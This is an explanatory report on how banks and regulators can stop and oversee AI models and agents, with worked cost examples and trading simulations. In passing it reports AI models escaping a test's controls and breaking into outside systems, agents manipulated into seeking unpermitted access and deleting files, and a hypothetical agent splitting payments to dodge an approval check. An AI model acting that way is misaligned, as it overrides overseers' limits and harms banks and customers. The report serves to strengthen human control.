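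Arranging deputies is harder than it looks. If each person on an out-of-hours list answers 80% of calls within three minutes, a list with one name fails one time in five. A list with three names fails less than one time in a hundred, but if the first two people don't answer, the caller waits six minutes before trying the third. At a loss of £200,000 a minute, that wait costs £1.2 million.

The calculation also assumes that people's absences are unrelated. Citigroup's mistaken sale in 2022 happened on a public holiday in Britain, when the desk's remaining cover was on leave. A bank could put someone in another time zone on the list, or pay someone to be on call. The regime lets a person without regulatory approval stand in for an absent senior manager for a limited period, but that person also needs to know which systems they can stop.

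Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK* lists clear ownership and defined escalation routes among the regulatory requirements for AI, but an untested route may fail the first time someone needs it at night. Trading firms must already test how they reach people with authority outside trading hours, and a bank could sensibly run the same test for its lending and payment systems.

### Who should be able to stop a system?

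Front-line staff can act fastest. In the earlier example of a system losing £200,000 a minute, staff took 10 minutes to assess the fault and decide what to do. If the duty manager could stop the system as soon as they noticed the fault, the loss would fall from £3 million to £1 million. A needless stop costs £500,000 in that example, so the bank saves money overall as long as staff make fewer than four needless stops for every real fault.

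Senior managers can see more of the consequences. The duty manager sees a currency model losing money, but the head of the division may also know that a client needs a large sum in dollars by noon, or that withdrawing quotes would seem to confirm rumours spreading about the bank. A senior manager can also weigh a loss in one department against harm in another. But this knowledge helps only if the manager can be reached and understands the situation quickly, and a manager whose bonus depends on the system may have a reason to wait.

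The balance depends partly on how much harm a stop can do. Suppose front-line staff may only cut the size of the model's trades, and a needless cut costs £50,000. In the earlier example, such a cut saved £1.56 million by reducing the loss from £3 million to £1.44 million, so the bank would gain even with 31 false alarms for every real fault. It could safely let anyone on the desk make the cut but allow only the duty manager to withdraw quotes entirely. Halting all of a bank's payments could frighten depositors, so the case for requiring a senior manager's approval is stronger, but someone with that authority would have to be reachable within minutes.

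It also makes sense to let many people stop a system but only a few restart it. A bank can usually reverse a needless stop quickly, but restarting a system that is still faulty repeats the loss. Commercial pressure is also likely to be strongest when the bank is deciding whether to restart, because clients are complaining and the business is losing revenue. Part of this idea is already in the PRA's rules on restarting algorithmic trading after a kill switch has stopped it.

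This compromise has two weaknesses. If 40 people can stop a system, an attacker can halt it by stealing any one of their passwords. And if only two people can restart it and both are asleep, a false alarm that should have stopped the system for ten minutes may stop it until morning. Those two people therefore need deputies too. For payments, where a stop does more harm with every hour, the bank should also set a deadline for deciding whether to restart.

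The larger group could include risk and compliance staff. According to Mondaq, the FCA expects these control functions to have the expertise to challenge AI and appropriate authority to intervene. A bank could meet that expectation by giving them the right to stop a system without the business line's consent.

### The Treasury Committee's complaint

The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that examines the Treasury and the financial regulators, opened an inquiry into AI in February 2025. It received 84 written submissions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). On 20 January 2026 it concluded that the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach exposed consumers and the financial system to "potentially serious harm", according to HFW's *AI in financial services*.

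The Committee asked the FCA for practical guidance before the end of the year on what consumer protection rules mean for firms that use AI and how well senior managers must understand their systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). It also called for AI-specific stress tests. The Committee cannot impose legal obligations, so the regulators could refuse.

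The law firm HFW thought the Committee's conclusion partly conflicted with the views of industry bodies. Firms had told the regulators in an earlier consultation that existing governance, including the senior managers regime, was sufficient for the risks of AI, according to the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023). Firms have an interest in avoiding new rules, so their answer is weak evidence that the regime works. They have also found it hard to tell how the existing rules apply to new uses of AI, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. A bank can therefore support the regime without knowing what it requires of a manager whose department has just bought an AI system.

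Parliament published the replies on 16 April. The Treasury said that existing rules require firms to manage the risks of technology, including AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The FCA pointed to its 2024 document explaining how the senior managers regime applies to AI. It also cited the Mills Review, a study of how AI could change retail financial services, which was still under way.

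The Bank of England denied the Committee's charge that it was taking a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter dated 1 April 2026, that the PRA had deliberately included factors relevant to AI in SS1/23 and intended to build on those principles during the year. The PRA had also made AI adoption a supervisory priority for 2026 and had discussed with chief risk officers how SS1/23 applies to AI, including how to validate and monitor models.

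The letter describes a good deal of work by the Bank, mostly surveys, meetings and analysis, but the Committee's complaint was that the authorities were watching AI spread without doing enough about it. SS1/23 is the Bank's best counterexample because it sets out what banks should do. The letter does not cover how well a senior manager must understand AI, a question the Committee had put to the FCA.

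### The FCA's answer in October 2026

The FCA published the guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October, more than two months before the Committee's deadline, and updated the page on 1 December. The guidance gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. It does not create new rules, and firms must judge which examples are relevant to their own use of AI.

On the Committee's question about understanding, the FCA does not expect senior managers to be experts in a model's technical detail, but they must understand it well enough to oversee and challenge its use in their area, according to an article on Mondaq. The same article states that a firm should be able to explain who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it. This is close to the distinction between the duty manager and the executive, although the person who oversees a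 model day to day does not necessarily have the right to stop it.

The FCA also found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding how to govern them, and had no clear route for escalating problems when risks emerged, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the regulator expects escalation triggers and fallback options. The regulator also warns that human review can create false comfort while faults in the model remain, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). An executive would therefore be unwise to treat having a reviewer as proof that they took reasonable steps.

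David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects (Rundle, 2026). He has a point about the required level of understanding, because managers can't check whether they understand a model "well enough". A more exact standard would be difficult to write for every kind of firm, but a bank could set its own. It might ask each responsible manager to explain, without help, what the model decides, which conditions would make it unreliable, who can stop it at short notice and what would take over. In early 2020, a manager who could explain which conditions would make a lending model unreliable would have known that payment holidays might hide borrowers in trouble.

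Managers also need current information. According to Legal 500, firms in the October survey reported controls on data risks before deployment more often than continuing monitoring and review. A manager who understood a model when the bank approved it may have little basis for challenging it a year later.

The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. A near miss may well be a case where someone stopped a system in time. If the reports also record who ordered the stop and how long it took to get permission, regulators could compare banks that delegate the power to stop a system with banks that reserve it for senior management. The argument over who should hold that power now rests mostly on reasoning and a few trading incidents.

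## AI agents in banks in 2026

An AI agent's work can continue after a bank stops the agent. When staff disconnect a lending model, it stops producing scores and leaves little to clean up. An agent that arranges the whole loan may already have written to the customer, moved money and passed part of the job to another program. Staff who stop it also have to revoke its access to other systems, find the tasks it started, and finish or reverse any that are incomplete.

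Financial firms are adopting agents quickly. In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 52% of financial-sector respondents said they used agents, though more than half of those were still running pilots (Khaleej Times, *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026). All the major US banks use agents, in areas including wealth management and payments, according to a November Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*.

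### What an agent leaves behind

Suppose a bank uses an agent to arrange loans for small businesses, and a bakery wants to move its £200,000 loan from another lender. The agent reads the bakery's accounts, sends an offer, pays off the old lender and registers the bank's claim on the bakery's premises. The claim lets the bank sell the premises if the bakery defaults. If the bank stops the agent partway through, what staff should do next depends on which steps the agent has completed.

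| Last step completed | What the stop leaves behind | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts read | Nothing has changed outside the bank | Return the application to the queue |
| Offer sent and accepted | The bank may be bound by the offer | Check the terms, then usually honour them |
| Old lender paid | The bank has lent £200,000 without security | Register the claim the same day |
| Claim registered | A complete loan | Review it later for errors |

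The case in the third row is the dangerous one because staff can't easily get the money back from the old lender, and if they leave the loan unfinished, the bank could lose most of the £200,000 if the bakery fails. The safe state is a finished loan, which the bank can reach only if someone knows how to register the claim by hand.

A busy agent leaves many loans unfinished. By Little's law, if the flow of work is steady, the number of unfinished tasks equals the number started each day multiplied by the days each one takes. An agent that starts 40 loans a day, each taking five working days because customers and other lenders are slow to reply, has about 200 unfinished at any moment. If a person needs 20 minutes to work out where each loan stands and what to do next, sorting them out takes about 67 hours, a full day's work for a little over eight people. A scoring model that takes a second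 per application would usually have nothing in progress.

Staff also need to check the steps the agent has already completed. The FSB warned in its June draft that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal, and that errors may occur before staff can intervene, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. If a task has 300 steps and the agent gets each one right 99.9% of the time, about 26% of tasks will contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent and nothing corrects them. Staff who continue from the agent's last step without checking the earlier ones would inherit those errors.

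### Cutting off access

Agents reach a bank's other systems with credentials, such as passwords, digital keys or temporary tokens. Disabling an agent's account does not always cancel a token the account has already received. Suppose an agent that pays suppliers' invoices receives a one-hour token at 9:50, and staff disable its account at 10:00. If the payment system checks only whether the token has expired, any copy of the agent that is still running can make payments until 10:50. At two payments a minute, it could make 100 more payments. With tokens that last five minutes, it could make at most 10.

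The agent may also have scheduled payments for later that day, or handed part of its work to a second agent that has its own credentials. Switching off the first agent doesn't stop the payments or the second agent. The FSB's draft describes agents connected to databases, other software and other agents, and TechInformed reports the FSB's concern that these links could turn one agent's failure into a wider problem. Staff can trace the connected work quickly only if the bank has already built its systems to label every new process with the agent that started it.

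It makes sense to first stop the agent's actions that are hardest to undo. Staff can block its payments in the payment system, which works even if a copy of the agent is still running. They can then revoke its credentials, stop the other processes and sort the unfinished tasks by urgency. In the loan example, they would begin with the loans where the bank has paid the customer's old lender but has no claim on the customer's premises.

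Sometimes a bank can let an agent finish the tasks it has started and give it no new ones. Suppose interrupting a loan costs £200 in staff time and delay, while a badly completed loan costs £5,000. Letting the agent finish is cheaper if fewer than 4% of the remaining loans would go wrong. This could work well when the bank is stopping the agent for an ordinary reason, such as a supplier closing down an old version. If an attacker might be controlling the agent, the bank should not let it finish, because its past error rate would no longer help predict how many loans would go wrong.

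Banks have reason to worry that attackers could manipulate their AI agents. According to DIGIT, a case study in the FSB's final report describes tests at a large life insurer in which agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. These tests covered only one insurer, so they are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a bank. But an agent that can delete files might delete the records staff need to reverse its work. A bank should give the agent read-only access to those records at most, and preferably no access.

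### Why the American guidance leaves agents out

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance does apply to other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants.

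The same footnote tells banks to use their own risk management and governance to decide what controls these systems need. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that agents are therefore still subject to the general expectations for banks. The footnote would be a weak defense for a bank that let an agent make payments with no way to stop it.

SR 26-2 would not have bound banks even if it had covered agents. The regulators state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may well buy their agents from suppliers, and the guidance gives them little help in controlling those agents.

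The guidance would also need new material to help much with stopping an agent. Under it, banks should monitor their models and have procedures for responding to problems, but it contains no instructions on kill switches. The suggested responses to a model that no longer performs as expected are to adjust its results, adjust the model or redevelop it. These are sensible remedies for a lending model that has drifted over several months, like those in Britain in 2020, but they are too slow for an agent that is sending wrong payments and do not deal with payments it has already sent.

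Some of SR 26-2's other advice would suit agents well. Like India's final guidance, it sometimes lets a bank use a model before validating it, with controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. A bank could similarly let a new agent prepare payments for a month before allowing it to send any. The regulators also want models to be challenged by independent experts with enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. For an agent, that standing could include the right to take away a permission.

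A single task can involve both a model and an agent. Suppose a fraud model correctly gives a customer called John Murphy a high risk score, and an agent then freezes the account of a different John Murphy. SR 26-2 covers the score but not the agent's action. The bank would find nothing wrong if it validated only the model, so it needs to test the model and the agent together, much as Citigroup needed to test its whole chain of trading systems.

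The fallback may also be outside the guidance, because SR 26-2, like India's final guidance, excludes simple fixed rules. An older statistical model would be in scope but might not be able to do the agent's job.

An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticises regulators for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about agents themselves. Regulators can reasonably defend the lack of detailed rules on validating agents, since such rules could soon be out of date. That defence is weaker for the lack of guidance on how to stop agents, because revoking credentials and tracing unfinished work depend on the bank's own systems, which change more slowly than AI does. India's guidance, by comparison, sets extra requirements for AI that acts on its own.

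American regulators may say more. When they issued SR 26-2, the OCC said it planned to issue a request for information, a formal set of questions to the public, that would cover banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

### What American banks changed after July

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped the controls around a cybersecurity test and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Reuters' sources knew of no banks affected by such incidents, but several large and mid-sized US banks set up teams to study how the models had got past their restrictions and whether the banks had similar weaknesses.

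Reuters relied on unnamed people in banking and the wider industry, and gave the number of sources for most of the measures they described.

| Measure | Sources | How it would help in a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing kill switches that disconnect an agent and identify processes it created | Four | Stops the agent and finds its other work |
| Separating agents from critical systems | Four | Leaves fewer systems to check afterwards |
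| Detecting an agent that uses an employee's credentials | Four | Shows which accounts staff need to block |
| Restricting agents' credentials and permitted activities | Two | Reduces the harm before anyone notices |
| Limiting how long an agent can keep working | One | Ends a fault that nobody has noticed |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do | One | Caps the damage even if the agent is fast |
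| Testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews | One | Keeps the service running after the stop |

The figures show roughly how well supported each measure is, but not how many banks have adopted it, and a bank that is reviewing its kill switches may have found that they work badly. The trials of backup processes probably matter most in a crisis, since a kill switch is of little use without a fallback. But they are among the least well documented measures, with a single source and no results.

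Limits on time and on work protect a bank in different ways. Suppose an agent handling complaints starts giving ten refunds a minute, of £200 each, to people who are not owed them. If nobody notices for three hours, the bank loses £360,000. Requiring a person to renew the agent's permission every 30 minutes would cut the loss to £60,000, provided the person checked the refunds first. A limit of 50 refunds per session would stop the agent after five minutes and £10,000. Both limits work without an alarm, but like other triggers they can leave work half finished, so the agent should stop between tasks where possible.

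An agent that uses an employee's credentials is especially hard to stop. Disabling the agent's own account would not end that access, and the bank's records would attribute the agent's actions to the employee. Staff could also lock the employee's account, but this might shut out the person who is supposed to take over the work, so the bank would have to be able to give that employee new credentials within minutes.

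One source told Reuters that banks need to record which systems an agent used, what it did and whether a person approved it. Banks are also making these records harder for agents to access. In the bakery's case, such a record would show at once whether the agent had paid the old lender. Without one, staff would have to search the payment system, the customer's file and the property register for each of the 200 loans.

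Banks are stricter with outside agents than with their own. They had already been blocking outside agents from operating in customers' accounts, and JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on its third-quarter earnings call that the bank would not let in just any outside agent. When an agent runs on a customer's computer or a technology company's servers, the bank can only refuse the agent's instructions, because it can't switch the agent off. To refuse them, the bank must be able to tell the agent from the customer.

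### When a person must approve

Requiring human approval can prevent an agent's worst actions, while a kill switch acts after something has gone wrong. The FSB's June draft called for limits on what agents can do and for human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size, according to Khaleej Times. In its final report of 15 October, the FSB asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA.

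The Financial Stability Board's final version is firmer than its June draft about high-risk uses, for which it calls more intensive oversight critical. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the intensity of oversight should depend on how important and risky a use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is. The June draft had already listed these factors, so the main changes seem to be the emphasis on high-risk uses and the more definite advice on triggers.

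A trigger based on the size of each transaction is easy to write but can miss a series of smaller ones. Suppose an agent needs approval for any payment above £10,000 and has instructions to pay invoices without delay. It might divide a £50,000 invoice into six payments of about £8,300, none of which needs approval. It could do this even if nobody designed it to avoid the check. A second limit on the total paid to each recipient in a day would catch these payments. Citigroup's London desk had a similar gap because it had no limit on whole baskets.

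A bank also needs enough staff to review the payments that require approval. If an agent makes 5,000 payments a day and 2% are above the threshold, staff must review 100. At five minutes each, that takes one person slightly more than an eight-hour shift. In a crisis, the bank may want people to review more of the payments, which means moving some of them from a human on the loop to a human in the loop. If it lowers the threshold so that 10% need approval, staff must review 500 a day, which takes five or six people. A bank that plans to lower its threshold in a crisis should decide in advance who will do the extra reviews.

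The bank should also decide what happens when nobody answers a request. Holding a payment is usually safer than sending it, but delaying a trade that protects the bank against a falling currency may be more dangerous than making it. The bank could set a different default for each type of action, and unanswered requests should follow its escalation path.

For the largest payments, a bank could require two people to approve separately. If each misses one wrong payment in ten and they work independently, only one wrong payment in a hundred will get past both. The second person may simply agree if they can see that the first has approved, so hiding the first decision until both have answered keeps the two checks more independent.

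Approval adds little protection if reviewers accept everything, and the FSB's draft advised firms to investigate those who do. A bank needs to know roughly when a run of approvals becomes suspicious. Suppose 2% of the payments an agent submits are wrong, and a careful reviewer would reject all of them. That reviewer would still approve 50 payments in a row about 36% of the time, because none of the 50 was wrong. The chance of 200 approvals in a row is less than 2%, so a run that long is a good reason to check the reviewer's work. The bank could estimate the agent's error rate by having another team check a random sample.

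This method becomes slow if the agent is much more accurate. At an error rate of 0.1%, a careful reviewer would approve 200 payments in a row about 82% of the time. The bank would then learn more by timing reviewers' decisions or by planting errors, which it must block later in the process in case a reviewer approves one.

### "Synthetic employees"

In June the FSB suggested that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their human resources controls accordingly. It removed this idea from the final report. Firms should instead recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, according to CNA.

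American banks seem to be moving in the other direction. A Reuters source said in November that banks were treating agents more like employees, with clearly defined credentials, permissions and limits. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. When an employee leaves, the bank closes their accounts and takes back their pass, and the same routine is useful for an agent. The comparison works for access because a payment system can check a person's permissions and a program's in much the same way.

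Comparing an AI agent to an employee works badly for judgement. A manager who tells an employee to clear a backlog of loan applications by five o'clock can normally assume that the employee won't approve them all to save time, but an agent given the same instruction might. An employee who has to stop work can also tell a colleague which customers are waiting for a call. An agent can produce a summary of its unfinished work, but staff should check it against the bank's own records, since the fault that made them stop the agent may also have made the summary wrong.

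The best practical reason for dropping the phrase is probably that the comparison could encourage managers to rely on instructions. Banks control employees partly by telling them the rules, and most employees follow them. One of Reuters' sources concluded from the July incidents that written instructions alone may not prevent an agent from taking unwanted actions. If an agent must never send more than £10,000 without approval, the payment system should reject any larger payment that hasn't been approved, whatever the agent's instructions are.

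Agents can also change faster than employees do. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it is given new tools or prompts. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist formerly at the OCC, told Reuters that agents can behave after deployment in ways that testing did not reveal.

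A stop procedure can become outdated when an agent gets new permissions, even if the procedure itself stays the same. Suppose a bank tests its kill switch in January, when an agent can only read invoices, and in June lets the agent pay them. A switch that disconnects the agent from the document store would pass the January test but would not stop the payments. The simplest remedy is to require anyone who gives an agent a new permission to show how to revoke it.

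### What the industry asked for

The FSB took comments on its draft until 22 July. Its *Summary of document history* (2026) lists responses from banking associations in the United States, Germany and Spain, among many others. The American Bankers Association called the draft "a solid foundation", according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA offers improvements for FSB’s ‘sound practices’ in AI adoption* (2026). The association wanted a better definition of machine learning and more examples from community banks. It also asked the FSB to reorganise and consolidate the practices so that banks of all sizes could apply them more easily.

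The FSB kept 12 practices, although the association had hoped for a shorter list. It strengthened its advice on agents, citing the comments it had received, growing interest among financial firms, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. It also added material on documentation, transparency and outside suppliers, according to DIGIT. These changes are not advice against using agents. PYMNTS reports that the FSB also tells firms to consider the risks of not adopting AI, including a weaker ability to detect and manage cyber threats.

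The association's concern about small banks is fair, because a long list of practices takes staff time that a community bank may not have. The FSB partly addresses it by letting smaller firms use only the practices relevant to them. But the danger of an agent depends heavily on its permissions. A community bank with one agent that can send payments needs to be able to cut off that access as quickly as a large bank does, and it will have fewer people to sort out the unfinished work. It could reasonably skip much of the paperwork and give the agent permission only to prepare payments, which staff would then send.

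The association also encouraged American regulators to draw on the FSB's practices in their own work on AI. That would fill part of the gap in SR 26-2. If the regulators go ahead with their request for information, they could ask banks how many minutes it takes to revoke all of an agent's credentials, and how long it then takes to list everything the agent has left unfinished.

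## Stopping many AI traders at once

When one bank stops a failing trading system, other firms usually keep buying and selling. If many banks stop their systems at once, or the systems all sell to limit their losses, each bank may protect itself while the market falls further. A bank can't solve this alone, since it doesn't know when its competitors' systems will stop or what they will do with their shares.

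The danger is still limited because few systems trade entirely on their own. In the October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46% of the firms that answered in full used agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). St. Clair reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) that human traders think agents that could replace them are some way off. But the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, warned in November that agents reacting to similar information could make markets more volatile. This could happen even if every agent works as intended.

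### Forced selling and missing buyers

Stopping many AI traders at once can push prices down in two ways. Loss limits can force systems to sell their holdings at whatever price they can get, and firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell can withdraw from the market.

Suppose ten banks trade a company's bonds, and each will buy £10 million of them for every 1% the price falls. If clients want to sell £50 million, the price falls by 0.5%. Now suppose eight of the banks use similar models, which all reach a loss trigger and stop quoting prices. The other two banks together buy only £20 million for every 1%, so the same sale lowers the price by 2.5%. If each of the eight models also sells its £10 million holding of the bonds, the two banks have to absorb £130 million and the price falls by 6.5%.

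Withdrawing quotes can be a good safe state for one bank's currency model because clients can get prices elsewhere, but it is much less safe when other banks' models withdraw too. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, has warned that trading agents could threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

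Forced selling also happens in markets without AI. When share prices fell around the world in November 2026, Charu Chanana of the investment bank Saxo said that simultaneous selling can cause more selling, particularly when investors have borrowed and have to sell, according to The Standard's *Global stocks crumble on AI worries* (2026). Investors that week were worried about the shares of AI companies, and the newspaper did not blame AI traders for the fall.

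### 400 agents in an artificial market

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated hundreds of agents trading the same share. They first gave 108 descriptions of a market, three times each, to the language models GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each time, the model had 300 shares and had to choose whether to buy, sell or hold. When there was no news, Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

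The simulated market has one stock, whose shares are worth $100 throughout, and runs for an hour in one-second steps. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, trading 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference. If someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price has to fall by about $2.50 before value traders buy them all. Selling the same number in four minutes, or 500 a second, makes the price fall by about $6.25, so the speed of selling matters as well as the amount.

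When the market is volatile, each sale moves the price by up to five times as much. Wang and Saxena based this on the American flash crash of 2010, when buyers and sellers became scarcer as volatility rose. Prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour.

Each agent manages 300 shares for a small investor and follows the decisions measured for one of the three models. It decides every four minutes, about as long as one published trading agent took, and sells its whole position in a single order. Ten minutes into the hour, the researchers introduced a false news report, a steady sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes to imitate the 2010 crash. They ran each version 50 times and averaged the deepest fall in price. These are the results for agents that followed DeepSeek's decisions:

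| Shock | No agents | 400 agents | 400 agents, halted by a loss limit | 400 agents, frozen after a sharp fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news report | 0.1% | 9.6% | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| Steady sale | 2.6% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Crash like 2010 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 9.2% | 9.2% |

The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%, but the agent keeps its shares. It also caps each agent's holdings at 300 shares. The freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. Both are simple rules that work without waiting for the language model.

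### Why a halt did better than a sale

Investors often use a stop-loss instead, an order that sells automatically once the price falls to a set level. When Wang and Saxena made the agents sell at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The total matches 50 runs for each combination of three shocks and three models. The 50 runs without a collapse were probably the combination of the steady sale and Luna's agents, where the price fell by only 2.6%, too little to trigger a stop-loss.

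The first agents to reach their limits sold, and their sales pushed other agents past their own limits. In calm conditions, each share sold lowers the simulated price by $0.0004. If all 400 agents sold their combined 120,000 shares in the same second, the price would drop by $48, even without the extra effect of volatility.

The freeze did not prevent a collapse in any of the 150 simulations of the 2010 crash, because stop-loss orders bypassed it. A bank that can freeze its trading agents should check whether their stop-loss orders would still trigger sales during a freeze.

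Wang and Saxena conclude that when many agents trade the same share, an agent that breaches a loss limit should stop trading and keep its position, as it would after someone used a kill switch. A halted agent may be stuck with a share whose value has really fallen, so they simulated true bad news that cut the share's value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held on. When agents stopped trading at the loss limit and kept their positions, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

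A stop-loss can still make sense for a single investor, whose sale hardly moves the price. A bank should probably be more cautious about automatic selling in markets where similar agents are common.

The freeze also triggered in calm markets, where it halted 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times an hour, partly because their own buying moved the price. Over an eight-hour day, that is about 19 halts, or more than three hours without new orders. A looser threshold cut the rate to 1.5 halts an hour and still prevented the agents from making the crashes much worse. DeepSeek's agents had 0.6 halts an hour at the stricter setting, so a bank would have to tune the threshold for the model it uses.

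The simulated 2010 crash deepened to 35.9% when DeepSeek's agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes. Wang and Saxena recommend using fixed rules outside the model for fast reactions. None of the 15 academic designs they reviewed described a halt that works without waiting for the model, although trading firms in Europe must already have kill switches for ordinary algorithms.

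### What the artificial market leaves out

The simulated share is thinly traded, and it takes more agents to disturb a larger market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents reacting to the false report lowered the price by at least 5% in every run. Real agents would also differ from one another more than the simulated ones. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, the share of runs in which 400 agents caused a fall of at least 5% dropped from 100% to 13%. With 600 agents, it was still 97%.

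A more serious weakness is that the value traders never run out of money or stop buying, so the price always recovers and holding on looks like a good decision. Wang and Saxena did test a market with half as many value traders. In that market, the simulated 2010 crash reached 18.4% without any agents, twice the usual fall.

The controls in the simulation stop small investors' agents, which are mostly selling when the trouble starts, but never stop the value traders. A bank's trading system may be one of the main buyers, and freezing it could deepen the fall in prices. The results therefore support halting agents that sell together, but do not show that every automated trader should be stopped.

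The simulated investors also own their shares outright, whereas a bank trading with borrowed money may have to sell to repay its lenders. Halting a bank's system may also leave it with a risk that somebody has to hedge by hand. In the simulation, nobody takes over from the agents, and the selling cannot spread to other markets because the agents trade only one company's shares.

### Project Logos

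The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, is building its own simulation, Project Logos, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The simulated traders are portfolio managers, who decide how to divide money between investments. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), researchers will compare, under controlled conditions, managers based on language models with managers that follow fixed rules. They want to see how the language models interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

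*Project Logos*, a one-page BIS summary, adds that the researchers will study how agents amplify a shock under stress and explore interventions that might change their behaviour. Testing a market-wide halt would fit the second aim. The partners plan a working prototype and a report but have not published results.

The fixed-rule managers are useful because they provide a comparison group, which Wang and Saxena lacked. If the fixed-rule and language-model managers sell together, the cause may be their shared information or constraints rather than the language models. But portfolio managers usually decide more slowly than the systems that quote prices, so the project may be more useful for understanding herding over days or weeks than for understanding a market that needs stopping within minutes.

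How well a halt works could depend heavily on the type of AI. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated experiments with two types. Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, coordinated closely but were prone to extreme behaviour resembling a bank run. Language models were less prone to runs, but they behaved differently from one another and were hard to predict. A halt designed for one type might come too late for the other or interrupt it needlessly.

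### Circuit breakers and Breeden's question

In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to "limit or stop trading market-wide" if faulty AI models cause a meltdown (Breeden, 2026). She did not propose a rule, but said simulations such as Project Logos could explore both this idea and building public policy goals into the agents' own objectives.

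South Korea already has a circuit breaker for the whole share market and a narrower measure, called a sidecar, for program trading, in which computers send orders for many shares at once. The exchange suspends program trading for five minutes if an index of share futures stays down at least 5% for a minute, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kospi sidecar triggered as AI jitters hit*. People can keep trading during those five minutes.

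The sidecar is probably the closest existing measure to Breeden's idea. The exchange used it at 10:16 am on Thursday 5 November, when the main share index was down 4.67%. On Friday the index fell by more than 8%, which triggered the circuit breaker and stopped the whole market for 20 minutes. The sidecar did not prevent the larger fall, but nobody can tell how far prices would have fallen without it.

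Both measures react to prices, which makes them quick and hard to dispute, but they can miss gradual selling. Wang and Saxena added a version of the American pause for individual shares, which keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes and stops trading if the price stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds. The pause never started in 300 runs with the false news report, because the agents' sales were spread over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. With 400 of DeepSeek's agents, the price still dropped by 8.2%.

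The pause did start about twice per run in the simulated 2010 crash, and it reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%. Existing circuit breakers would therefore help against some crashes caused by AI, but they are not a full answer to Breeden's question.

### Who would hold the power

Breeden did not say who would operate a market-wide stop. An exchange is the natural choice for shares, since it sees every order on its market and can block orders within seconds. But banks trade most currencies and bonds directly with clients and with each other, so no single exchange could stop that trading. A regulator or central bank could cover more markets, though it would rarely see orders in real time.

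A regulator would also depend on each bank to carry out its instruction. If 30 banks each have an independent 90% chance of reaching someone with authority within five minutes, the chance that all 30 do so is only about 4%. On average, three would still be trading after five minutes. Banks would need an escalation path for orders from outside as well as for alarms from their own staff.

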